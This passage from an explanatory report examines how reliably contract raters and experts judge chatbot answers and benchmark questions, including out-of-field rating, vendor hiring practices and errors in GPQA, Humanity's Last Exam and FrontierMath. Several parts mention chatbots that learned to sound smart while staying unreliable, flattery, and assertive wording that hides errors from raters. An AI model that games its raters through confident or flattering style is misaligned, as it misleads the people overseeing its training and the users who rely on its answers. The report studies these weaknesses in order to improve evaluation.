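| At least once a month | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

The 87% appears to include everyone who didn't answer "never". If "regularly" means several times a week or more, the figure is 46%, which is still a large share.

The survey answers can be roughly converted into a share of tasks by assuming that "several" means three, that "at least once a month" means once, and that everyone does 32 tasks a day, five days a week. On average, respondents would then lack the training for about 2.4% of their tasks, and more than three-quarters of those tasks would come from the 20% of respondents who meet them every day. The average could easily be higher, because someone who struggles with half of her tasks would tick the same box as someone who struggles with three. But the estimate suggests that the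 West Coast super rater belongs to a minority with an unusually large share of such tasks, and that an average over all raters would not reflect his situation.

The survey can't settle how often raters grade answers outside their field, for three reasons. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested it on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, and some of them moderated content or rated search results instead of grading chatbots. Some respondents may also have meant training in the task itself, not in the subject of the answers, so the tasks they reported may not all have involved out-of-field ratings.

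Records of skipped tasks, the obvious alternative, have a similar weakness. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skip or escalate a task because the estimated time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. The records therefore mix tasks that raters had no time for with tasks they didn't understand. Google would need to ask raters why they skipped a task, as it does in Search.

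### Why counting specialist prompts is not enough

It would be simpler to measure what share of chatbot users' questions concern health, law, mathematics or science. This would say how many specialist questions people ask, but not how many out-of-field ratings a company collects. Three quantities connect the two:

- s, the share of rating tasks that contain specialist prompts
- m, the share of those prompts that reach a rater trained in the right field
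- k, the share of the remaining specialist prompts that raters skip

The share of all tasks that end in an out-of-field rating is then

s × (1 − m) × (1 − k)

A company has a good deal of control over how often its raters grade answers outside their field. In an example with invented numbers, 20% of a vendor's tasks are specialist, 10% of these happen to reach someone with the right training, and raters skip half of the rest. Out-of-field ratings then make up 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9% of tasks. If the vendor forbids skipping, as Google did for Gemini, the share doubles to 18%, although users are asking the same questions. If it also sorts prompts by subject, so that 80% of specialist tasks reach a suitable rater, the share drops to 4%.

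The share of specialist questions among those sent to raters (s) differs from the share among those users ask, because a company chooses which questions to send. It may favor hard ones, since two answers to an easy question are often equally good and comparing them teaches the model little. The topic of a question is also a poor guide to its difficulty. "Is paracetamol the same as acetaminophen?" is about medicine, but any rater can check the answer in seconds. "Do I have to pay my late aunt's credit card bill?" sounds like a request for everyday advice, but the answer depends on the law where she lived.

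The best public evidence for m is accounts of how vendors assign work. If they assign prompts without regard to subject, m depends on how well the raters' degrees match the questions by chance. In a workforce with many writers, teachers and humanities PhDs, m could be fairly high for questions about novels and close to zero for questions about chemotherapy. GlobalLogic presumably knows what its raters studied, so it could calculate m for each subject without asking them for more information.

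### Items that annotators marked unfamiliar

Researchers sometimes let annotators say that they can't judge an AI answer, and a few publish how often this happens. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines whether a user's complaint about an answer helps a chatbot improve it. AI models did most of the judging, and two human annotators, one experienced in annotation and the other a specialist in code and mathematics, checked samples of the results. They could mark an item "unfamiliar" if they lacked the expertise to evaluate it.

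| What the annotators checked | Items | Marked unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a planted error really made the answer to a hard prompt wrong | 64 | 2 (3.1%) |
| Whether a model had correctly decided that a user's feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question | 165 | 11 (6.7%) |
| Whether a revised answer to a hard prompt had fixed the planted error | 110 | 16 (14.5%) |
| Whether a revised answer from a real conversation had dealt with the user's complaint | 65 | 2 (3.1%) |

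The hard prompts come from a collection of 500 difficult user questions, mainly in software engineering, mathematics and logic. The team that produced the 14.5% rate included a specialist in the subjects that came up most, and a team of English teachers would presumably have marked more of the prompts. But ordinary users ask easier questions on average, and the rate in the sample from real conversations was only 3.1%. Both samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 9% to 22% for the hard prompts and about 1% to 11% for the real conversations.

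How often the annotators felt out of their depth depended on the task as well as the prompt. On hard prompts, they felt this way about 3.1% of items when confirming that a planted error was an error, and about 14.5% when deciding whether a revision had fixed it. Contract raters often have a harder job than either, since nobody tells them where the error is or whether there is one.

A low count of unfamiliar items doesn't mean that the other judgements are sound. After excluding the 16 unfamiliar items, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report strong agreement on the hard prompts (a kappa of 0.81), apparently between the annotators and the AI judge. For the real conversations, where the annotators had set aside only two items, kappa was 0.24. An unnoticed lack of expertise could be part of the reason. But a real user's complaint also often doesn't say what the correct answer would be, so the annotators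 and the judge had less to go on.

The counts from this study and the super rater's account are compatible with raters meeting questions they know they can't check in roughly 3% to 15% of tasks, if they receive questions on every subject and can't skip. The higher end is more likely when the company selects hard prompts. This range is a judgement from weak evidence, and it counts only the questions that raters recognize they can't check. The true share of out-of-field ratings should be higher, but none of these sources shows by how much.

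Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried having people compare two answers and choose the better one. They stopped after a small trial because the answers were too long for annotators to track small details and the topics required expertise in too many fields. GlobalLogic's raters have handled answers of 500 words or more, on any subject, in 15 minutes.

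## Expert raters hired through Mercor and Scale AI

Mercor and Scale AI sell AI companies access to people with professional training, but hiring through them doesn't guarantee that raters grade answers in their own field. Even with a large pool of graduates, the cardiology answers may not go to a cardiologist. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with college, master's or doctoral degrees. Both figures appear in Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next*, for The Verge and New York Magazine. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts the English text, and 科技迷M (2026) published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

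### How the vendors screen applicants

Mercor uses software to interview applicants. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes a structured 20-minute video interview. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer, told Dzieza that a male voice called Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a contract, on condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

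According to the news site Bianet, AI interviewers on such platforms assess applicants' cadence, enunciation and use of filler words as well as the technical depth of their answers. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate depends on the number of applicants as well as the hiring standard, and it doesn't show whether those accepted are the best judges of AI answers or the most fluent speakers. On Reddit, PhD holders who failed to get contracts complained that they could see no pattern in who got them, though rejected applicants are not the most reliable source on this.

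Scale AI recruits through Outlier, a platform it owns and manages. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that Outlier's work is often pitched at people with backgrounds in fields such as medicine, economics and science. Nieman Lab found that journalists also work there, some with more than a decade of experience, and that the platform's tasks include grading the factual accuracy of answers. Journalists are used to checking claims in fields they never studied, so they are better suited to this task than most graduates. However, they usually check such claims by calling an expert, which a contractor with a timer and a confidentiality agreement can hardly do.

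### Matching people to tasks

If a vendor gives each task to the next free rater, the share of specialist prompts that reach someone trained in the right field (m in the previous section) is

m = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

p is a field's share of the specialist tasks, and q is its share of the raters. The table shows the result for an invented vendor whose raters all have PhDs. The last column shows the best result the vendor could get by sorting tasks by subject, if every rater completes the same number of tasks.

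| Field | Share of specialist tasks | Share of raters | Matched by chance | Matched by sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30% | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Law | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Natural science | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 23% | 70% |

Without sorting, 77% of this vendor's specialist prompts go to someone from the wrong field, even though every rater has a doctorate. Hiring twice as many people in the same proportions would not change that. Sorting triples the matched share with the same workforce. To match the remaining 30%, the vendor would need more doctors and mathematicians, or clients willing to wait. The table's fields are also broad enough that a dermatologist would count as a match for the diltiazem question.

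Mercor matches people to projects. It contracts biologists, software engineers and mathematics PhDs to label data for companies including OpenAI and Google, according to Gazetteer SF. *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, mentions poets who earn $150 an hour grading poetry. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a video editor who has spent six months captioning and rating video clips.

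Within a project, though, workers may have to compete for tasks. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and she told Dzieza that everyone dropped everything and went at them like piranhas until none were left. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked for a similar firm. The client cut the time allowed per task while the workforce tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

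Such a queue does no harm if all the project's tasks and workers are in the same field. In a mixed project, it matches people to tasks by chance, as in the fourth column of the table, or by who clicks fastest. It also gives workers a reason not to skip unfamiliar subjects, because they may not get another task that day. Longreads quotes Dzieza's view that making decent money takes speed and luck as well as the right expertise.

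The documented mismatches at these vendors are mostly milder than the chemotherapy task at GlobalLogic. Crossing Hurdles, the recruiting firm that first led Katya to Mercor, had advertised copywriting work. On her second project, she instead evaluated chatbot conversations with users in Malaysia and Vietnam, many of whom seemed to be practicing English. She had to judge whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone, which a writer can do well. She would have been less able to judge whether its explanations suited a Vietnamese learner, but nobody seems to have asked her to do that.

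Dzieza also describes an aspiring screenwriter who was assigned to record himself giving financial advice by phone. He didn't grade anything, so this wasn't out-of-field rating, and the client may have wanted only the sound of a natural conversation. It would be a problem, though, if a developer later used the recordings as examples of good advice.

At Outlier, the reported mismatch was the opposite, as educated people did work that needed none of their training. Contractors described tagging people on Facebook and Instagram, and a doctoral student had to transcribe pornographic audio despite earlier assurances about content. These tasks may be unusual. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers interviewed more than 50 contractors from Outlier and its competitors, and nearly all of them helped train language models, for example by writing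 prompts or evaluating answers.

Scale AI has replied that it offers flexible work and that contributors choose when and how they take part. According to Eastern Eye, a source familiar with the company told reporters that contributors don't have to handle material they find uncomfortable. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about pornography, but it doesn't address what happens when contributors are comfortable grading answers on a subject they know nothing about, such as tax law.

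Scale AI can match people to subjects when a client asks, as it did for NVIDIA's science and mathematics tasks. How well a vendor matches its raters to subjects may therefore depend on what the AI company specifies and pays for.

### Rubrics that experts write and others apply

Experts are expensive. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering specialist questions, and OpenAI used their answers to train its models. One question required comparing laboratory methods for testing genetic variants and making a recommendation for a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours and cost around $200. A GlobalLogic super rater who earns $20 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a task is paid $5 for it.

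An AI company can spread the cost by asking experts for rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid. Contractors sometimes write these for Mercor, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing a bar exam. Dzieza found that some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to judge chatbot answers. He attributes the demand to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding smart but were still unreliable.

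A rubric can let a layperson grade answers to a specialist prompt. For the question about the father's heart, a cardiologist might write, "The answer must not recommend diltiazem." A rater who has never heard of the drug could check this in seconds and would mark down Answer 2 despite its tidy table. Half an hour of one expert's work could then support hundreds of accurate ratings of different answers to the same question.

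The rater still can't catch an error that the cardiologist didn't foresee. Verapamil, a related drug, is also dangerous for this patient, but an answer recommending it would pass a rubric that mentioned only diltiazem. A better rubric would name both drugs or their class, but no list covers everything a chatbot might write. Rubrics also take time to write. Katya's first project had her write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and each task took several hours. That is feasible for a prepared set of questions, but hardly for the constant stream from ChatGPT's users.

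OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, run by the vendor Handshake AI, is an example of matching workers to their own fields when a company prepares material in advance. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that the project has 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Each one invents a worker based on their industry experience and writes a realistic assignment for that worker. In one example, a theater's financial manager needs a payroll spreadsheet that follows a musicians' union contract. According to Business Insider text reposted by Business News Orange County (2026), Handshake reviews each submission twice, once with an industry expert who checks job-specific details, and OpenAI then reviews it again. The expert's review matters most for accuracy, because a general reviewer could confirm that the spreadsheet opens and adds up but miss that it ignores an overtime rule.

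### Project Lily

Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily review real ChatGPT conversations. Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them, and Mercor handles their pay. One contractor told Cox the pay was more than $50 an hour, and The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* adds that this person lives in North America. That is well above what GlobalLogic paid its super raters, but one contractor's rate is little evidence of what the others earn, and the higher pay doesn't show that Mercor assigns Lily's prompts by field of expertise.

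Reviewers first read the prompt, which can include the whole conversation and sometimes comes with an overview of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT about. They then summarize what the user wants. Finally, they critique several ChatGPT answers and rate them on a scale from one to seven.

The reviewer's written summary could reveal a lack of expertise before it affects a rating. A reviewer who summarizes the daughter's question as "wants a drug to slow her father's pulse" has left out his weak heart, the fact that determines which answer is safe. Someone checking the summaries could discount the scores that followed, although there is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

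According to Cox, reviewers see a prompt only after they click on a task in their dashboard. Unless the dashboard shows the subject beforehand, they can't choose tasks on subjects they know. Under the guide, reviewers must also escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. A cardiology question could be beyond a reviewer's knowledge without meeting either condition.

In one guide that Cox saw, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance", and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Much of the work seems to concern style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists flattery, emojis, a patronizing tone and "AI-speak" among the faults that reviewers look for. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found information, but not to claim to know what something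 feels like. A reviewer described the work as "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

Tom's Hardware also says that reviewers don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. It is summarizing Cox's reporting secondhand, so its claim deserves less weight than the guide's own wording, which includes accuracy. They can both be true if accuracy is part of the ideal but reviewers are responsible only for the errors they happen to notice.

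### What the narrower task leaves unchecked

If Tom's Hardware is right, OpenAI asks its reviewers mainly about things any careful reader can judge, such as whether an answer is condescending. A reviewer with no medical training could then grade both heart answers without making up a factuality score. This approach would be nearly the opposite of Google's 2024 rule for Gemini raters.

She would still have to decide which mistakes are obvious, and that depends on her training. A cardiologist would easily see that recommending diltiazem to this patient is a mistake, but almost everyone else would miss it. Reviewers of the same answer would therefore flag different errors, and an answer without flags might be correct or might have been reviewed only by people who couldn't recognize its errors. The narrower task reduces the need to match reviewers to prompts but doesn't remove it.

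Someone else has to check the facts. Tom's Hardware infers that OpenAI probably has at least one other team for this, which is plausible for a company that pays experts $100 an hour elsewhere. What matters then is how the company combines the two sets of scores. Suppose Lily reviewers give the beta blocker answer a 5 and the tidier diltiazem answer a 6, while specialists score their accuracy at 5 and 1. If OpenAI adds the scores and multiplies accuracy by a weight w, the totals are

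- beta blocker answer: 5 + 5w
- diltiazem answer: 6 + w

The safe answer wins whenever w, the weight on accuracy, is greater than 0.25. But if no specialist has graded this pair, the diltiazem answer wins on style alone. A reward model trained on both kinds of score might predict the missing specialist score if specialists had graded enough similar answers.

### Contractors removed for using AI

Vendors that sell human judgement also have to make sure their contractors supply it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. All three said reviewers may not use AI in their work, and two said people had lost their positions for doing so. One called using AI the surest way to get removed quickly. Another contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which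 the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

These contractors seem to have turned to AI because of boredom and time pressure. The contractor with the letter wanted "a little boost" and took no joy in the work. A retail expert in Dzieza's feature, whose job was to write prompts that a chatbot would fail, knew her field, but her limit per task had dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder for them. Neither Cox's sources nor Mercor said that contractors used AI because they didn't understand the subject, though raters who don't understand it may well do the same.

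The ban on using chatbots can deprive an out-of-field rater of useful help, because a current chatbot may be far better at cardiology than she is. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 medical answers, 10 of them wrong, and a rater asks ChatGPT to check them. It approves all 90 correct answers but catches only 2 of the 10 errors, so her labels are 92% accurate, compared with about 50% if she had tossed a coin. Her labels are still nearly worthless to OpenAI, because it could have asked ChatGPT itself, and they miss 8 of the 10 errors it was paying her to find. Using a different company's chatbot would help if the two made different errors, but OpenAI would then be paying a contractor to relay a competitor's output.

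Enforcement can also work against real experts. The contractors who check other people's work are not allowed to use AI detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion, but a cardiologist would also finish the diltiazem comparison very fast. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, which should protect her most of the time. They also must not explain why they suspect AI, so that offenders can't learn to hide it, but this makes it harder for a wrongly accused expert to defend herself.

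These checks would probably miss a fourth contractor who spoke to Cox. The contractor had worked on models for several AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If a vendor has three people rate each pair and takes the majority, one saboteur can't outvote two competent colleagues, but on a specialist prompt where only one of the three knows the field, the saboteur and a confused colleague can outvote the expert.

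## Two exams that tested what credentialed people can verify

Vendors publish very little about how accurately their raters grade specialist answers. The closest measurements come from two exams that researchers wrote for AI models, since people also had to answer or check the questions. For GPQA, skilled people from outside a field spent half an hour or more on each question. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam worked in their own fields but spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, one of the vendors in the previous section, organized Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

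### GPQA

Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023. Its full name ends in "Google-Proof Q&A" because its questions should defeat anyone who relies on a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-choice questions. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field then tried to answer them. So did highly skilled non-experts, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. These non-experts are the closest match to a super rater who gets a question outside her own subject.

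The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they identified in retrospect. The non-experts got 34%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so these scores overstate what both groups knew. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, her expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

which makes k about 0.53 for the experts and 0.12 for the non-experts. Despite all that searching, the non-experts found the answer to only about one question in eight.

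Contract raters often compare two answers. If one is right and the other wrong, guessing picks the right one 50% of the time, so someone with the same knowledge would choose correctly with probability k + (1 − k)/2, where k is the probability that they know the answer.

| | Score on GPQA | Share known (k) | Expected score with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they identified later | 74% | 65% | 83% |
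| Non-experts | 34% | 12% | 56% |

The correction for guessing is crude, because people can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. Someone who rules out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three scores 33%, almost exactly what the non-experts scored. If she saw only the right answer and one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random, she could rule out the wrong one a third of the time and would guess otherwise. She would then be right in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67% of cases. But a chatbot's wrong answers are probably harder to rule out than the weakest option in an exam, so the true figure may be nearer 56%.

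Adding raters of this kind helps little. If three raters are each right 56% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 59% of the time. It would take about 37 of them to match one expert who is right 77% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading web page, adding more raters doesn't help.

GPQA also has a subset called GPQA Diamond, made up of the 198 questions (44% of the exam) that two experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. A majority vote among the non-experts could not have produced the right answer to any of them. The experts' perfect record on this subset is no evidence of their ability, because it includes only questions that both of them had answered correctly.

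### From answering to grading

Rating a chatbot's answer can be easier than taking an exam. If an answer claims that x = 3 solves an equation, a rater can substitute 3 and see whether it works, even if she couldn't have solved the equation herself. She can also look up a cited source. But nothing in the diltiazem answer can be checked this way, and the chatbot's confident tone may sway her. A chatbot's answer can also contain dozens of claims, while an exam option may be a single number.

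GPQA's questions are also much harder than most of what raters see. They were written to defeat web search, whereas a search for diltiazem and heart failure would probably turn up the warning. Annotators in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also felt out of their depth less often with revised answers from real conversations than with revised answers to hard prompts. On ordinary questions about health or tax, skilled laypeople with a search engine should score well above 56%.

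However, the non-experts spent at least twice as long on a question as the GlobalLogic raters who have 15 minutes for a task. A rough estimate of 56% to 67% seems fair for a careful rater with plenty of time on the hardest specialist prompts, and a hurried rater would presumably do worse.

### How reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including ecology, law and classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 people wrote them, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Contributors could become co-authors of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and compete for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions.

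Reviewers saw only questions that had already stumped several AI models. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, adds that reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, which were the source of the 2,500 questions in the public set.

The requirement to defeat AI models favored questions with wrong official answers. When a contributor's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails to match it, so the question looks hard. Suppose that all 70,000 attempts were separate questions and that 5% of them, or 3,500, had wrong official answers. If no model gave those wrong answers, all 3,500 would pass. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, more than five times their original share. The real numbers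 surely differ, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again. But the error rate was almost certainly much higher among the questions that reached reviewers than among all the questions contributors submitted.

The same thing can happen with rating tasks. If a company selects prompts where its chatbot disagrees with an existing label, it will collect both hard prompts and prompts with bad labels.

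The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and chose submissions from their own domain, a much better match than GlobalLogic's raters seem to get. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. The guidelines estimated three to five minutes per review, about as long as the shortest time limits Google's raters have described.

The instructions asked reviewers to check whether an answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", not to establish that it was right. It was fine if a reviewer lacked the knowledge to do this, or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues confirm that reviewers didn't have to verify a solution's full rationale if this would take longer than that, and that they concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines.

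Reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5, mainly for difficulty, originality and form, and could mark it "Unsure" if the answer didn't convince them. For the second round, the organizers picked reviewers who had given thorough feedback in the first. These reviewers read the earlier comments and scored the question again, and then the organizers gave final approval. The second scale also mostly rated how difficult and interesting a question was, so a question could pass both rounds without anyone solving it.

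The five-minute rule was obviously meant to limit the reviewing workload. If a full check takes an hour, checking 13,000 submissions once would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But fully checking only the 2,500 questions that made it into the exam would have taken 2,500 hours, which is not much for a project with nearly 1,000 expert contributors. Finding the right specialist for each question would have been harder.

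The organizers looked for errors afterward. Scale AI announced a bug bounty, offering rewards to people who found significant errors in the questions. The organizers also recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of the questions. When a student flagged an error, the organizers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed.

### The audit by FutureHouse and the organizers' reply

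In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for scientists, published its own audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse ran Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, on the exam's 321 text-only questions in these subjects, and that independent specialists also took part. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The slightly lower figure in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. The article also reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted version of the exam.

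Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They asked experts to review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had proposed, and reported a lower rate of disagreement. They had also audited two samples of 200 questions from the whole exam, using the first to find and fix common flaws.

| Who checked | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
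|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts it | About 30% |
| The exam's organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| The exam's organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after a full review | About 18% |
| The exam's organizers | The whole public exam | Experts disagree after a full review | 15.4% |

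If the last figure comes only from the second sample of 200 questions, its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 21%.

Phan and colleagues argue that one dissenting expert isn't enough to show that an answer is wrong. In several cases, a reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not turn up. Others ask for the most plausible of several options, so a reviewer who expects a perfect answer will object unfairly. These are good reasons to doubt the 30% figure, and so is the role of an AI agent, which can misread a paper or miss a relevant one.

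The lower figure also has a weakness. In a full review, the question's author gets to reply, and the author has a reputation, a co-authorship and possibly prize money at stake. For 7% of the questions, an expert objected but the final verdict went the other way. Some of those experts will have been wrong, but in other cases the author may have won by being more persistent, as GlobalLogic's raters said happened in their meetings about disputed scores. The case of the reviewer with the decades-old paper shows that one person can be right when everyone else is missing the same fact, and that person could equally be the expert who objects.

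Even 18% is high, since it means that about one in six questions that people with graduate degrees had reviewed twice still had an answer that other experts disputed. Phan and colleagues rightly note that experts disagree especially often about health, so some of these answers may be contested rather than wrong. But a company that trains a reward model on contested answers would still be teaching it that one side is correct.

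### The corrected version of 2026

Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly. The most thorough published correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops AI models. They re-examined all 2,500 questions.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the worked solution. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times, which helped show where the official answer might be wrong. Alibaba's own experts made the decision, and they accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two separate teams of specialists proposed repairs to the rest, and an internal expert chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues left the remaining 689 as uncertain and labeled each with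 the kind of expertise needed to settle it.

The 73% includes questions that weren't necessarily wrong. Some of the revised questions had a correct answer and only a flawed explanation or a formatting error. Zhai and colleagues also accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and they didn't try to repair questions in subjects such as the humanities, where they considered correctness too hard to establish.

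Zhai and colleagues found that 38% of the biology and medicine questions that failed their first stage had an invalid answer. If questions in these subjects failed that stage about as often as the rest of the exam, around 28% of all the biology and medicine questions have invalid answers, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The two audits aren't fully independent, because Zhai and colleagues knew of FutureHouse's.

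One of the corrected medical questions describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The official answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells in the brainstem. The correction places it in the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A neurologist could presumably have spotted the error well within five minutes, so the time limit doesn't explain every error. A reviewer with a graduate degree in medicine who chooses a medical question can still be outside their field if the question is about neurology.

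Zhai and colleagues also tested AI models on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's score on these rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models they report gained 30 points or more. The uncorrected exam had probably marked many correct answers wrong. The gains may be inflated, though, because AI models helped find the errors and suggest repairs. An expert who is unsure may accept the answer that several models agree on, and models will then score well on that question.

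Most of the specialists were master's- or PhD-level researchers recruited by two outside suppliers, so they resembled the experts that AI companies hire through Mercor or Scale AI. They had the advantage that a second team worked on the same question, and they could leave a question unresolved. People with similar credentials had reviewed the original exam, so the results probably differed more because of how the work was organized than because of who did it.

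### Errors by specialists in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Anyone with enough skill can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI reported, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them.

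A month later Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers behind this percentage:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

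The errors came from the expert mathematicians who wrote and vetted the problems, not from contract raters. Not all of the errors made the official answer wrong, and the share of problems with a fatal error may have been closer to the one-third given in the May notice.

These mathematicians were better qualified to judge the problems than almost any rater is to judge a chatbot's answer. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution without solving the problem independently can easily make the same mistake. The Tier 4 problems had no more errors than the easier ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the errors. Perhaps authors and reviewers took more care with the Tier 4 problems.

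In the AI-assisted review, an AI system flagged many errors that specialists had missed, and people then checked its work. Instead of only banning chatbots, as Mercor does, a vendor could use an AI system to flag possible errors and have a qualified rater decide whether each one is real.

### Wrong answers in the tests that raters take

Vendors can check raters by hiding gold questions, tasks whose answers the vendor has already set, among the ordinary ones. This works only if those answers are correct. If 15% of a vendor's specialist gold questions had the wrong answer, about the rate of disagreement in Humanity's Last Exam, a rater who always picked the better of two answers would score 85%. She would fail a target of 97%, like the one GlobalLogic's workers described.

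A less knowledgeable rater could score higher than the expert. If, whenever the official answer is wrong, it favors the longer, tidier response, a rater who shares that preference will match it on the questions where the expert loses marks. The vendor might then remove the expert, keep the other rater, and record an improvement in quality.

Vendors' gold questions are probably easier than the questions in these exams, and their error rate may be far below 15%. A question didn't have to be one that AIs failed to qualify as a gold question, so gold questions should also contain fewer of the errors that this filter lets through. A vendor can check the error rate cheaply by letting raters contest gold questions and sending the disputed ones to a specialist who hasn't seen the official answer.

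## What raters judge by when they cannot check the facts

The GPQA results show how often capable people fail outside their field, but not whether their errors are random or systematic when a chatbot has already given them an answer. Several experiments offer evidence on this, but their participants were mostly freelancers and volunteers for paid online studies, so the results apply only roughly to Google's and OpenAI's contract raters.

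### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to answer either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, then marked errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The chatbots did everyday tasks, such as summarizing a news article or explaining how to make sloe gin. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

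| Style of answer | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did | Most that the workers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

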